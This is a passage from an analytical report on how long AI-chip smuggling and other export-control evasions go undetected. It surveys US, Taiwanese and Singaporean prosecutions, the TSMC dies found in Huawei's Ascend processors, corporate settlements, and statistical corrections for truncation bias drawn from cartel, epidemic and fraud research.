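Bloomberg counts one more American case, a scheme to send chips through Thailand that the government made public in March 2026 after stopping it. Nvidia said its checks on customers had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. If no chips got through, the scheme has no lifetime to measure, so a table of lifetimes does not reflect the authorities' success in stopping it.

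Dennis adds up four of the cases and reaches $974 million. This total counts only $510 million for Supermicro, the value of the servers allegedly diverted during three weeks of 2025. Counting the full $2.5 billion of purchases would raise the total to nearly $3 billion, with Supermicro making up more than four-fifths of it. Neither total measures what reached China, because prosecutors have not specified how much of the $2.5 billion did, the Hao Global figure includes failed attempts, and the Janford figure is money received. Estimates of total smuggling rely on other evidence.

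### Taiwan, Singapore and Megaspeed

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, have pursued another case involving Supermicro servers. *Albatron GM detained in Nvidia-linked Supermicro smuggling probe* (Chen, 2026) reports that on 30 June 2026 they detained Kevin Lu, the general manager of Albatron Technology, an authorised distributor of American brands. *Super Micro says two Taiwan staff detained in probe* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that a court detained two Supermicro employees. On 24 August the prosecutors indicted nine people. They allege that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 entered China, or about 600 chips if each server held the usual eight. The headline *Taiwan Reportedly Indicted NVIDIA Employees For Exporting Prohibited AI Servers To China* (Dent, 2026) describes some of the nine as Nvidia staff, but this needs confirming because the people detained in June worked for Supermicro and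 Albatron.

The B300 went on sale in 2025, so at most about 18 months can have passed between the first of these shipments and the June detentions. This is a tighter limit on the lag than counting from the start of the controls would give.

More than a year earlier, in February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the machines. The government valued the servers at about $390 million and said they had gone on to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips. K. Shanmugam, the law minister, said the investigation had followed an anonymous tip. The charges concern alleged lies to the suppliers, so a court could convict the men without deciding where the servers ended up.

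Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the dispute in Washington, is a weaker case than any of these because the claim that it diverted chips comes from the press and politicians. The *New York Times* reported in October 2025 that American officials were examining whether Megaspeed was helping Chinese companies evade the controls. The newspaper said Megaspeed had split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products. Nvidia replied that its own checks had found no diversion.

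A company with Chinese connections could have a lawful reason to buy many chips, because the rules generally allowed companies to rent out chips abroad to Chinese firms until November 2026. Knowing where the chips are would settle much of the matter, but a visit to a data centre can establish only what was there that day. If there was a scheme, it cannot have started before Megaspeed began buying in 2023, and American officials had their first warning by October 2025 at the latest, so the detection lag would be under three years. That lag would not include the time officials then took to act, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained about.

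### Nvidia's position

Nvidia has argued that smuggling chips is not worthwhile. After the ALX arrests, it called smuggling "a nonstarter" because diverted products get no service, support or updates. In December 2025, according to Gizmodo, it described reports of elaborate smuggling schemes as "far-fetched". Cameras recorded Sun preparing the replicas that same month. In March 2026, after the Supermicro indictment, a spokesperson called diversion "a losing proposition across the board" and the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective" (quoted in Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*).

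The argument about support has some merit, since large clusters break down often and need updated software. But if the allegations are right, Chinese customers bought hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers knowing that Nvidia would not maintain them. Reuters reported in 2025 that repair shops in Shenzhen were fixing banned Nvidia chips, so customers had other options for repairs.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who would report to both the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the board. Three days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that a Justice Department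 official told senators the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

The testimony adds little to Sun's guilty plea eight weeks earlier as evidence that smuggling happens, but it is more useful as a reason for caution about earlier denials. Nvidia sells mostly to server makers and distributors, and in the Supermicro case the alleged lies were told one step further down the supply chain. Nvidia could therefore sincerely report that it had seen no smuggling on that scale while the servers were on their way to China.

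### How to read the dates

The table below turns the known dates into limits on the detection lag.

| Case | Detection lag, at most | First known step to public charges | Standing, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | 2 years 9 months | weeks | charged |
| Janford Realtor | 2 years 2 months | unknown | charged |
| Hao Global | 12 months | at least 2 months | owner pleaded guilty, two others charged |
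| Supermicro | 22 months | 7 months | Sun pleaded guilty, Liaw denies the charges, Chang at large |
| Earthmade Computer | 3 years 11 months | none shown | charged |
| Taiwan | about 18 months | about 2 months | charged |

No lag can be longer than the controls have existed, which is about four years, and the limit was lower when prosecutors brought the earlier cases. The controls were two years and nine months old in July 2025, so the ALX figure is the longest lag any chip scheme could have had by then. The Earthmade figure is the age of the controls on the day of Lui's arrest, and the real lag may be far shorter.

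The end dates can also make the authorities' discovery of a scheme look later than it was. Prosecutors usually charge a conspiracy up to the moment they broke it up, which is why the ALX period stops in the month of the search and the Janford period in the month of the indictment. But the Janford shipments had stopped ten months before the charges, partly because agents had intercepted the later ones, so the authorities must have known about the scheme for some time before the charged period ended.

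Start dates are more likely to be too late than too early, because prosecutors charge what they can prove and the earliest deals tend to leave the fewest records. In the Supermicro case, the conspiracy allegedly began around October 2023, but the purchases that prosecutors total begin in 2024, so counting from those purchases would shorten the measured lag by three months or more. Legal time limits have not yet affected the chip cases. The usual limit for federal crimes is five years, so prosecutors can still charge exports dating back to the first day of the controls, which prosecutors in the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair could not do.

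The published files give the least detail on how the authorities found out. Shanmugam mentioned a tip, and Supermicro's audit came days before the government's hold, though nobody has shown that one caused the other. Rajaraman and colleagues note that investigators reconstructed the ALX and Earthmade shipments from shipping and payment records months or years later. Such records show how agents proved a case once they had a suspect, but seldom what first led them to investigate.

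The table is also weighted towards schemes that American agents could reach. Geng, Yang, Hsu, Liaw and Lui all lived in the United States, and agents arrested Sun in California. Chang stayed in Taiwan and has not appeared in court. A broker who bought from distributors in Asia and never visited America would be much harder to charge. If such a scheme had begun in early 2023 and were still running, it would already have lasted longer than any detection lag that prosecutors have firmly dated.

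## Settlements, press reports and chip teardowns involving large companies

Large manufacturers have also broken export controls, sometimes because an intermediary misled them and sometimes because they kept supplying a customer after the government banned such sales. These cases often come to light when a journalist obtains a document or a laboratory takes a product apart, and many end in a negotiated penalty. The most important case for AI chips involves TSMC, which made the computing parts of Huawei's AI processors while American rules forbade it to supply Huawei.

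### The TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

An AI processor such as Huawei's Ascend 910B packages one or more dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, with stacks of fast memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC lawfully made the original Ascend 910 until September 2020, when the American rules barred it from supplying Huawei. Reporters later attributed the 910B to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

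TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart and sells its findings, showed otherwise. Analysts in such laboratories open the package, strip the die layer by layer and photograph it under electron microscopes. Each manufacturer's process leaves its own dimensions, such as transistor spacing and memory cell size, so analysts can recognise a process they have measured before. The original Ascend 910 was a good point of comparison because TechInsights also analysed its TSMC process, wiring layers and memory cells.

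TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside* dates the findings to 9 October 2024, and Bloomberg (2024) made them public on 22 October. TweakTown also writes that TSMC learned of them on 23 October, but that date is too late, because a source told Reuters on 22 October that TSMC had notified the US government about two weeks earlier. The first warning therefore came on or shortly after 9 October, unless an intelligence agency already knew.

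The teardown identified the manufacturer but not the customer or the date of the order. Heise's *Surprise* considered an innocent explanation at the time, that the chip could have come from Huawei's stockpile. Huawei had reportedly stockpiled chips worth billions of euros in 2020, and a laptop it released in late 2023 contained a TSMC processor made in 2020. TSMC's orders suggested a different source, because Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered a die that matched the one in the 910B. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo within weeks.

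Sophgo was a believable customer for TSMC. According to Heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*, it designs AI chips for tasks such as video analysis. Its reported co-founder runs Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines that relies on TSMC and had much to lose. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Sophgo on the same restricted trade list as Huawei, which does not require a trial.

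TSMC could perhaps have noticed earlier. Heise argued that nobody could order such a chip without TSMC realising what it was making. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a paper co-written by a former TSMC lawyer for the Washington think tank CSIS, says manufacturers had found it hard to detect customers who misdescribed a chip's performance. But TSMC needs the complete layout of a die to manufacture it, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that Sophgo's die closely resembled the Ascend 910, which TSMC had made itself. Someone who compared the two would probably have asked questions.

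The order might have been illegal even if Sophgo had kept every chip. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC should not have made this design for any company headquartered in China, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). If so, the evasion started with the first deliveries to Sophgo, regardless of when Huawei received the chips.

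### How many dies got through, and the rules that followed

The start date is the least certain in the case. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* and the research group Epoch AI both place Huawei's purchases in 2024. The Reuters story in Claims Journal refers to production "in recent years", so some of the dies may be older. If production began in 2024, detection took at most about nine months. Part of that delay was unavoidable, since a laboratory cannot open a processor until it has been built and sold.

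Government officials put the number of dies at more than 2 million, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Heim estimated nearly 3 million, and *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated more than 2.9 million. Huawei's later Ascend 910C uses two dies, and industry sources told CSIS that about 75 per cent of the units survived packaging. On these figures, Huawei could make between 750,000 and 1.1 million working 910Cs from the dies if it had enough memory.

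Epoch AI estimates that the wafers cost roughly $500 million. That fits Reuters' report that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more, since American rules allow a fine of twice the value of the forbidden transactions. The two numbers may not be independent, because the $500 million figure could have come from halving the possible fine. Notebookcheck later wrote that TSMC had been fined, but it seems to have misread the story, since Reuters described the fine only as a possibility and found no public action against TSMC by April 2025.

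The Commerce Department responded quickly. In November 2024 it ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips of 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI. (The nanometre figure labels a generation of manufacturing, and smaller means newer.) Manufacturers had been relying on what customers told them about a chip's performance, but the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025 requires them to presume that any processor made at 16 nanometres or below is a controlled AI chip, unless an approved designer or packaging company vouches that it is not.

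Chinese designers could not become approved, but they could still use an approved packaging company outside China. Some of them had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre production until 19 November 2026, according to a Reuters source cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). On that date a new rule narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption, as Morrison Foerster explains, and TSMC can no longer clear affected Chinese designs by checking their specifications itself. TSMC has told staff to halt those orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets an American licence, and to look more closely at customers' parent companies and overseas subsidiaries. The method Sophgo used was closed to Sophgo in about two weeks but stayed open to other companies for two years.

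Nobody recovered the dies, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of them in 2026, two years after deliveries stopped. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, and that both numbers would have been much lower without TSMC's dies. When analysts opened a 910C in 2025, they again found a TSMC die, which TSMC said was the same one that TechInsights had examined a year earlier.

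In May 2025 the Commerce Department also advised that finished 910B, 910C and 910D processors were probably made in breach of American rules, and that anyone who buys, finances or uses one is therefore presumed to break those rules too, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from BIS Announcements and Guidance*. This may discourage foreign buyers, but American officials have little means of enforcing it inside China, where most of the processors are.

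### ZTE and Skycom

Reporters exposed two earlier evasions by Chinese telecommunications companies. On 22 March 2012 Reuters reported that ZTE had sold Iran's largest telephone company a system that could monitor calls and internet traffic. The story relied on a packing list of about 900 pages, which included American hardware and software that the US embargo barred from sale to Iran. ZTE, a company listed on two stock exchanges, had signed the contract itself, whereas Iran's nuclear buyers had used small traders to conceal their purchases.

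ZTE pleaded guilty in March 2017. According to the Justice Department, it had sent about $32 million of American goods to Iran without licences between January 2010 and January 2016. It stopped after the Reuters story, then resumed while federal agents were investigating and hid the new sales from its own defence lawyers. The detection lag was two years and two months, and the response lag was three years and ten months, though shipments paused for part of the response lag. ZTE paid $892 million in 2017. A year later, the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the responsible employees, and the company paid another $1 billion.

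Skycom was a Hong Kong company that Huawei described as a local partner in Iran. On 30 December 2012 Reuters reported that Skycom had offered embargoed Hewlett-Packard equipment to an Iranian mobile operator two years earlier. A month later Reuters reported that Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, had sat on Skycom's board. Canadian police arrested Meng at Vancouver airport in December 2018, at the request of the United States.

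In September 2021 Meng agreed to a statement of facts with American prosecutors. According to the statement, Huawei controlled Skycom and had it move about $100 million through a bank's dollar accounts between 2010 and 2014, at least partly for work in Iran. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Meng in 2022, and she paid no fine. Huawei pleaded not guilty, and in July 2025 a judge in Brooklyn refused to dismiss most of the case against it.

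### Seagate, Cadence and Bosch

American rules barred Seagate, a maker of hard disk drives, from supplying Huawei without a licence from 17 August 2020. Its two competitors, Western Digital and Toshiba, stopped selling to Huawei. Seagate decided that the rule did not cover its drives, and its chief financial officer told investors so that September. It shipped Huawei more than $1.1 billion worth of drives before stopping in September 2021, and paid $300 million to settle the case in April 2023. Because Seagate acted openly, its detection lag of one month does not indicate how fast authorities find hidden schemes. The response lag of a year is more informative, because officials did not have to uncover the sales before acting.

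Cadence, a California company, sells software and equipment for designing chips. In February 2015 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China's National University of Defense Technology, which it linked to supercomputers for nuclear weapons work. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university under the alias Central South CAD Center. According to the Justice Department, a sales manager told colleagues to use the alias in English and the university's real name only in Chinese characters. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over exports worth about $45 million. The last of those exports was in September 2020.

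The date of the first warning about Cadence is uncertain. The company received a Commerce Department subpoena in February 2021, after the sales had ended. But the department had added the alias to the university's entry on its restricted list in June 2019. If officials knew then that Cadence was supplying the alias, they allowed the sales to continue for another 15 months.

In a 2026 settlement, Bosch, the German engineering group, agreed to pay $36 million for shipping sensors and software to Huawei without a license between September 2020 and September 2024 (Evertiq, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei*, 2026). The penalty was half the value of the sales, which came to $72 million (Morales, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*, 2026).

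| Case | Start | First warning | End | Detection lag | Response lag | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies, through Sophgo | 2024, possibly earlier | about 9 October 2024 | October 2024 | at most about 9 months if production began in 2024 | about 2 weeks | none public by April 2025 |
| ZTE | January 2010 | March 2012 | January 2016 | 2 years 2 months | 3 years 10 months | $892 million, then $1 billion |
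| Huawei and Skycom | 2010 | December 2012 | 2014 | 2 to 3 years | 1 to 2 years | no fine on Meng; Huawei contests the charges |
| Seagate | August 2020 | September 2020 | September 2021 | 1 month | 1 year | $300 million |
| Cadence | February 2015 | February 2021 at the latest | September 2020 | at most 6 years | minus 5 months or longer | over $140 million |
| Bosch | September 2020 | not public | September 2024 | unknown | unknown | $36 million |

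The start dates for Seagate, Cadence and Bosch are the dates the rules changed, because the companies already had these customers. The Skycom row starts from the dollar payments in Meng's statement. Starting from 2007, when Huawei already controlled Skycom, would make the detection lag about five years.

### Who noticed first

Reporters gave the first public warning in the ZTE and Skycom cases, and a laboratory gave it for the TSMC dies. Compliance staff did not make the first known discovery in any of the cases, although TSMC reported to Washington promptly once it heard of the teardown. In the other cases, the conduct was often hidden from staff who might have objected. Cadence's sales team used the alias to get past colleagues, and the Supermicro insiders allegedly got past their auditor in a similar way. Bosch avoided criminal prosecution by cooperating, but how its sales were discovered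 is not public.

Competitors often know about evasion but seldom tell the authorities, as far as the public record shows. Western Digital and Toshiba almost certainly noticed that Seagate was taking over their Huawei business. An internal ZTE document from 2011, which the Commerce Department later published, recommended copying a rival, code-named F7, that shielded itself by using a separate company to do business in embargoed countries. Journalists concluded that F7 was Huawei. If so, ZTE understood the Skycom arrangement more than a year before Reuters wrote about it, and treated it as a model.

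### The evidence that large companies leave

A teardown can expose forbidden manufacturing but not a forbidden sale. Huawei sells its processors, so a laboratory can get hold of one. A smuggled Nvidia chip is harder to obtain because it usually sits in a private data centre, and opening it would only confirm that TSMC had made it for Nvidia, which is legal.

Published revenue figures can reveal covert sales. Patel and colleagues allege that after the United States restricted HBM in December 2024, two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, moved Samsung's memory into China by packaging it in chips that did not work. Both companies publish their revenue every month, and analysts saw it jump. Patel and colleagues shared the claim privately in January 2025 before publishing it, and they report that revenue has since returned to normal. Epoch AI used the excess revenue to estimate how much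 memory got through, but calls the result highly speculative, since a distributor's revenue can also rise for legitimate reasons.

Nvidia's accounts gave investigators a similar clue about where to look. CSIS notes that customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of the company's revenue in one year, while only 2 per cent came from goods shipped there. Many multinational companies handle their invoices in Singapore, so the gap does not prove smuggling.

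Large companies also have to answer questions afterwards. Seagate's executives had to explain to shareholders why the company was still selling to Huawei, and a listed company that receives a subpoena usually has to disclose it if the matter could be expensive. It will also hand over documents and pay a fine to keep its access to American technology. A company like Janford Realtor has no shareholders to inform and can close quickly. Even in the TSMC case, most of the evidence came from the firms on either side of Sophgo, the private company in the middle.

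### What a settlement leaves out

A settlement contains only the facts that both sides could accept. When Seagate paid, its chief executive said the company had believed its sales were lawful, and no judge decided whether its reading of the rule was reasonable. Meng's statement binds only her, and Huawei still disputes the charges. The two sides also negotiate the period covered, and the government has little reason to spend years proving an earlier start if the company will pay for the part already proved. Settlements are therefore more likely to understate how long an evasion lasted than to overstate it.

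Guilty pleas are somewhat stronger evidence, since the company admits the conduct before a judge, but nobody cross-examines witnesses about when officials first learned of it. Even a plea can rest on false assurances, as ZTE's did, and the Commerce Department discovered those only because it kept checking.

Some evasions never lead to a settlement. When the Commerce Department believes a company has broken the rules, it typically sends a proposed charging letter that gives the dates and value of the alleged violations, and the company has 30 days to reply. If such a letter to TSMC became public, it would probably give the month when production for Sophgo began.

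## Statistical studies of hidden offences, and why known cases mislead

Any list of dated evasions omits slow cases that have not surfaced yet, a bias called truncation. A chip-smuggling scheme that began in January 2025 can be on a list compiled in December 2026 only if someone discovered it within 23 months. If discovery takes five years, the scheme will not be on any list until 2030. The list therefore understates the average time to discovery, and understates it more when schemes are multiplying, because more of them are recent. Epidemiologists, economists and accountants have dealt with similar biases, and their studies also give rough rates at which authorities discover other hidden offences.

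### How growth shortens the known lags

Suppose that every hidden scheme has the same constant hazard rate, h, and that the number of new schemes starting each year grows at a rate g. Both rates are continuous, so an h of 0.2 means that about 18 per cent of hidden schemes come to light within a year, and a g of 0.5 means that starts multiply by about 1.65 each year. The share of schemes whose lag exceeds L years is then e^(−hL), where e is about 2.718, and the average lag is 1/h.

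Schemes discovered after a lag of L years must have begun at least L years ago. Because the number of new schemes has been growing at rate g, only a fraction e^(−gL) of all schemes so far began that early. A lag of L is therefore rarer among discovered schemes than in reality by that factor, and its frequency falls with L as e^(−hL) × e^(−gL) = e^(−(h+g)L). A hazard rate of h + g would produce the same pattern, so the average lag among discovered schemes is 1/(h+g) rather than the true average of 1/h.

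If H schemes are hidden and the authorities discover them at a yearly rate h, the number discovered, D, rises by hH a year. If the hidden and discovered numbers both grow at a yearly rate g, that rise also equals gD, so gD = hH. There are then h/g discovered schemes for every hidden one, and the discovered share of the total is h/(h+g).

With h = 0.2 and g = 0.5, the true average lag is 5 years. The observed average is 1/0.7, or 1.4 years, and the authorities have discovered 0.2/0.7, or 29 per cent, of the schemes. Someone who took 1.4 years as the true average would conclude that half of all schemes are discovered within a year.

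*Estimation in emerging epidemics* (Britton and Scalia Tomba, 2018) shows the same bias in the time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. Researchers usually measure this interval backwards, by asking new patients who infected them. While an epidemic is growing, most of the possible infectors caught the disease recently, so short intervals are over-represented. In the paper's simplest model, an interval that really ends at rate γ appears to end at rate γ + r, where r is the epidemic's growth rate. This is the formula above with different symbols. With typical values, a researcher who used the uncorrected intervals to calculate the epidemic's growth would overestimate it by 50 to 100 per cent.

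The observed average cannot separate h from g. Every row in this table gives the same list of cases:

| Hazard rate h | Growth rate g | True average lag | Observed average lag | Share discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.7 years | 1.4 years | 86% |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 2.9 years | 1.4 years | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 years | 1.4 years | 29% |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 20 years | 1.4 years | 7% |

More cases would not separate h from g, because the whole distribution of known lags depends only on their sum. An analyst needs other evidence on g, the growth rate of evasion.

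*Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* describes the same bias in hospital records and adds that it shrinks late in an outbreak, when most cases are old. The Cold War evasions are similarly old, since breaches of CoCom's rules have had more than thirty years to come out. Some are certainly still undiscovered, but probably because nobody will ever find them, and correcting for growth cannot account for those.

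### Why four years of controls is too short a window

The formulas above assume that schemes have been starting for a long time. The chip controls are only about four years old, which shortens the observed average further. With h = 0.2 and g = 0.5, a four-year window lowers the observed average from 1.4 years to just under one year, and the share discovered from 29 to 22 per cent. Even if schemes had started at a steady rate throughout the four years, with no growth, the observed average would be 1.2 years, far below the true average of five.

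The next table keeps g at 0.5 and the window at four years, and changes only the hazard rate.

| Hazard rate h | True average lag | Observed average lag after four years | Share discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 years | 13 months | 7% |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 11 months | 22% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 9 months | 43% |

A tenfold difference in the true average lag changes the observed average by only four months. Even if schemes started at a steady rate and the authorities discovered almost none of them, the few known lags would average only 16 months, a third of the 48-month window. A set of chip cases with lags of about a year is therefore almost no evidence that the authorities discover schemes quickly.

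AIDS researchers had a similar problem in the 1980s. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* reanalyses 295 people who caught HIV from blood transfusions and who entered the data only if doctors diagnosed AIDS between 1982 and 1986. Someone infected in 1984 could appear only by falling ill within about two years, although untreated HIV typically takes around a decade to cause AIDS. Statisticians can correct for this by giving extra weight to patients who had little chance of being in the data. But the weights become extreme for the longest incubation times, which almost never had a chance to appear, so the paper's method limits them. Weighting also can't correct for lags with no observed cases, and the chip controls are too recent to have produced a lag of six years.

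Grouping schemes by the year they began would keep growth in the number of schemes from distorting the estimated lag. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* calls this the forward approach, in which researchers follow everyone infected in the same period until a later event, such as the onset of symptoms. It would not help much yet with chips. Among schemes that began two years ago, those already discovered would have an average lag of about 11 months if the annual discovery rate, h, were 0.2 and about 10 months if it were 0.5. Telling those apart reliably would take more than a hundred cases, and prosecutors have brought only about half a dozen that can be dated.

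### How often authorities catch price-fixing cartels

Cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices, resemble smuggling schemes because several parties must keep a secret for years while continuing to do business. Courts have also convicted enough cartels to study them statistically.

Bryant and Eckard's *Price Fixing* (1991) used data on 184 cartels from 1961 to 1988 to estimate that American authorities had at most a 13 to 17 per cent chance of indicting a given price-fixing conspiracy in any one year. The model assumes that cartels form at random at a constant average rate and that each has a constant chance of ending. Under those assumptions, the annual rate is one divided by the average duration, so 13 to 17 per cent corresponds to an average duration of about six to eight years.

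Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, applied the method to cartels that the European Commission had convicted since 1969 and got 12.9 to 13.3 per cent. García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín (2019), in *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, got 10.7 per cent for Spanish cases from 2011 to 2018. Ivaldi and colleagues got 24 per cent for more than 200 cartels in developing countries, so the agreement between the American and European figures may be partly luck.

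García-Verdugo and colleagues also describe a method that Ormosi borrowed from ecology. Biologists estimate a fish population by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. Ormosi treated companies convicted of price-fixing as marked fish and looked at how often the European Commission caught them again. He put the annual probability of detection between 10 and 20 per cent for most of the period from 1985 to 2009. The method would probably overestimate the probability of detecting smuggling, because officials watch a company like ZTE much more closely after its first offence.

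### What the discovered cartels reveal about the rest

All these percentages come from cartels that the authorities caught, and economists disagreed about which way this biased the estimates. Bryant and Eckard suspected that uncaught cartels last at least as long as caught ones, which would make the true chance of getting caught lower. Levenstein and Suslow pointed out that short-lived cartels may dissolve before anyone notices them, which would make the known ones unusually long-lived.

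Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, worked out when each side would be right. In their model, a cartel can collapse on its own in any year, or the authorities can discover it. If the chance of each is the same for every cartel, the discovered cartels are an unbiased sample, because the authorities discover the same fraction of cartels at every age. This agrees with the truncation formula, 1/(h+g), because Harrington and Wei assume that cartels have always formed at a steady rate, so g = 0 and the formula becomes 1/h.

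The average duration of known cartels is biased when cartels differ in certain ways. If some are much easier to discover than others, they are overrepresented among known cases, and because they also end sooner, the known average is too short. If some are much more likely to collapse, they often end undiscovered, and the known average is too long. In most of Harrington and Wei's simulations, the error was under 20 per cent either way. They then used data on 224 American cartels that began between 1960 and 1985 and lasted 5.8 years on average. They concluded that this average could be up to 15 per cent too low or 10 per cent too high, so the true average was probably between 5.3 and 6.8 years.

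Harrington and Wei estimate that a cartel has a 17 per cent chance of ending each year, but that figure covers both collapse and discovery. The data cannot separate the two, which undermines a common reading of the earlier studies. The authorities catch most cartels if discovery accounts for 15 of the 17 percentage points, but about 88 per cent escape if it accounts for only 2. Harrington and Wei cite a brief to an American appeals court that inferred from such studies that more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected, and they show that the studies support no such figure. One of the two researchers admits to having made a similar mistake.

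Smuggling has the same ambiguity, since schemes can end without the authorities stopping them, as the Khan network's deliveries to Iran did. If schemes end on their own at a rate c and nobody discovers them afterwards, the average known lag becomes 1/(h+c+g) and the share discovered becomes h/(h+c+g). Adding c = 0.2 to the earlier example lowers the known average from 1.4 to 1.1 years and the share discovered from 29 to 22 per cent. The assumption that nobody discovers finished schemes is a little too strict, because Kumagai's letter exposed Toshiba Machine's sale after the last delivery.

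Harrington and Wei grouped the cartels by the year they began, as in the forward approach. When they repeated the analysis on cartels that began between 1985 and 2004, with records that stopped in 2004, nearly every combination of discovery and collapse rates fitted the data equally well. To find out why, they went back to the older cartels and removed the 43 that had lasted more than ten years, and the results became almost as vague. Dropping every cartel that began in an odd year, nearly half the sample, hardly changed the estimates. Their most important finding for chips is that the estimates depended on the long cases, because chip controls are too recent to have produced any.

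They also left out most cartels from after 1993, when the United States began giving more lenient treatment to companies that confessed, because that change could have altered the rate of discovery. The United States has changed its chip rules almost every year, so even assuming a constant hazard rate since 2022 is generous.

### An experiment with Arthur Andersen's clients

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) studies fraud without using durations. In 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal that also brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen had audited roughly a fifth of large American public companies, all of which then needed a new auditor and came under suspicion from journalists and investors. The paper compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets of more than $750 million. It counts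 frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003.

The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. Dividing the rate of exposed fraud at the other companies by the rate at Andersen's clients then gives the share of frauds that normal scrutiny catches. If some frauds at Andersen's clients stayed hidden, the true share is lower, so the result is an upper limit.

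The result depends on what counts as fraud:

- **Securities fraud that auditors detected:** 29 per cent
- **Accounting restatements, apart from clerical errors:** 34 per cent
- **All securities fraud:** 47 per cent
- **Enforcement releases by the Securities and Exchange Commission:** 52 per cent

Dyck and colleagues trust the two lowest figures most, because new auditors are good at finding bad accounts but less likely to find, say, undisclosed price-fixing. Combining those two gives their best estimate of 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45 per cent. They conclude that about 10 per cent of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

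Dyck and colleagues found no sign that Andersen's clients committed more fraud than other companies in 1998 to 2000, which is evidence against the objection that Andersen was simply a bad auditor with bad clients. Their measures included statistical warning signs in the accounts as well as exposed frauds. The difference between the two groups also disappeared in 2004 to 2006, once the extra attention had faded. However, the figure of 29 per cent rests on only 21 frauds.

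It is also unclear whether one third is the share that ever comes to light or only the share that came to light within those 25 months. On the second reading, the hazard rate would be about 0.19 a year, close to the cartel estimates. Dyck and colleagues favour the first reading. They argue that if the scrutiny had only brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway, Andersen's former clients should have had fewer frauds left to expose after 2003, and they did not.

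A similar test for chips would need a group of buyers who came under sudden scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. For instance, officials could check every customer of a distributor that had collapsed and compare the results with those for its competitors' customers. The Supermicro prosecution would not work as a test, because suspicion of one of the company's buyers prompted the scrutiny. More simply, tax offices audit some returns chosen at random, so that what they find does not depend on whom they already suspect. Officials could do the same for chips by tracing a random sample of exported servers, provided that inspectors could visit wherever the servers were supposed to be.

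### Tips and the 12-month fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for investigators, surveys its members every two years about people who defraud their employers. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before discovery. A third were discovered within six months, and 5 per cent lasted more than five years.

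A constant hazard rate fits these figures quite well. A median of 12 months implies a rate of 0.69 a year, at which 29 per cent of frauds would surface within six months and 3 per cent would last beyond five years. The actual spread is slightly wider, as one would expect if some frauds are easier to catch than others. The rate is almost the same as the h + g of 0.7 in the first worked example, where most of the total was growth. But employee fraud is an old offence and can hardly be growing by 65 per cent a year, so discovery probably accounts for most of the 0.69 here.

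The sample is biased in both directions. Each examiner described the largest case they had completed since January 2024, and longer frauds cost more, so long ones are probably over-represented. The sample also omits frauds that nobody discovered and those whose perpetrator the examiner could not identify with reasonable certainty.

Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common source. Employees gave 55 per cent of the tips, customers 21 per cent and suppliers 11 per cent. Organisations with a hotline or similar channel discovered frauds after a median of 11 months, against 17 for those without, but organisations with hotlines probably take other precautions too. Frauds that victims learned about only from the police had lasted a median of 24 months. Frauds by owners and executives lasted 23 months, against 8 for those by ordinary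 employees. The Supermicro case fits that pattern if the charges against its co-founder are true.

### How far the comparison with smugglers holds

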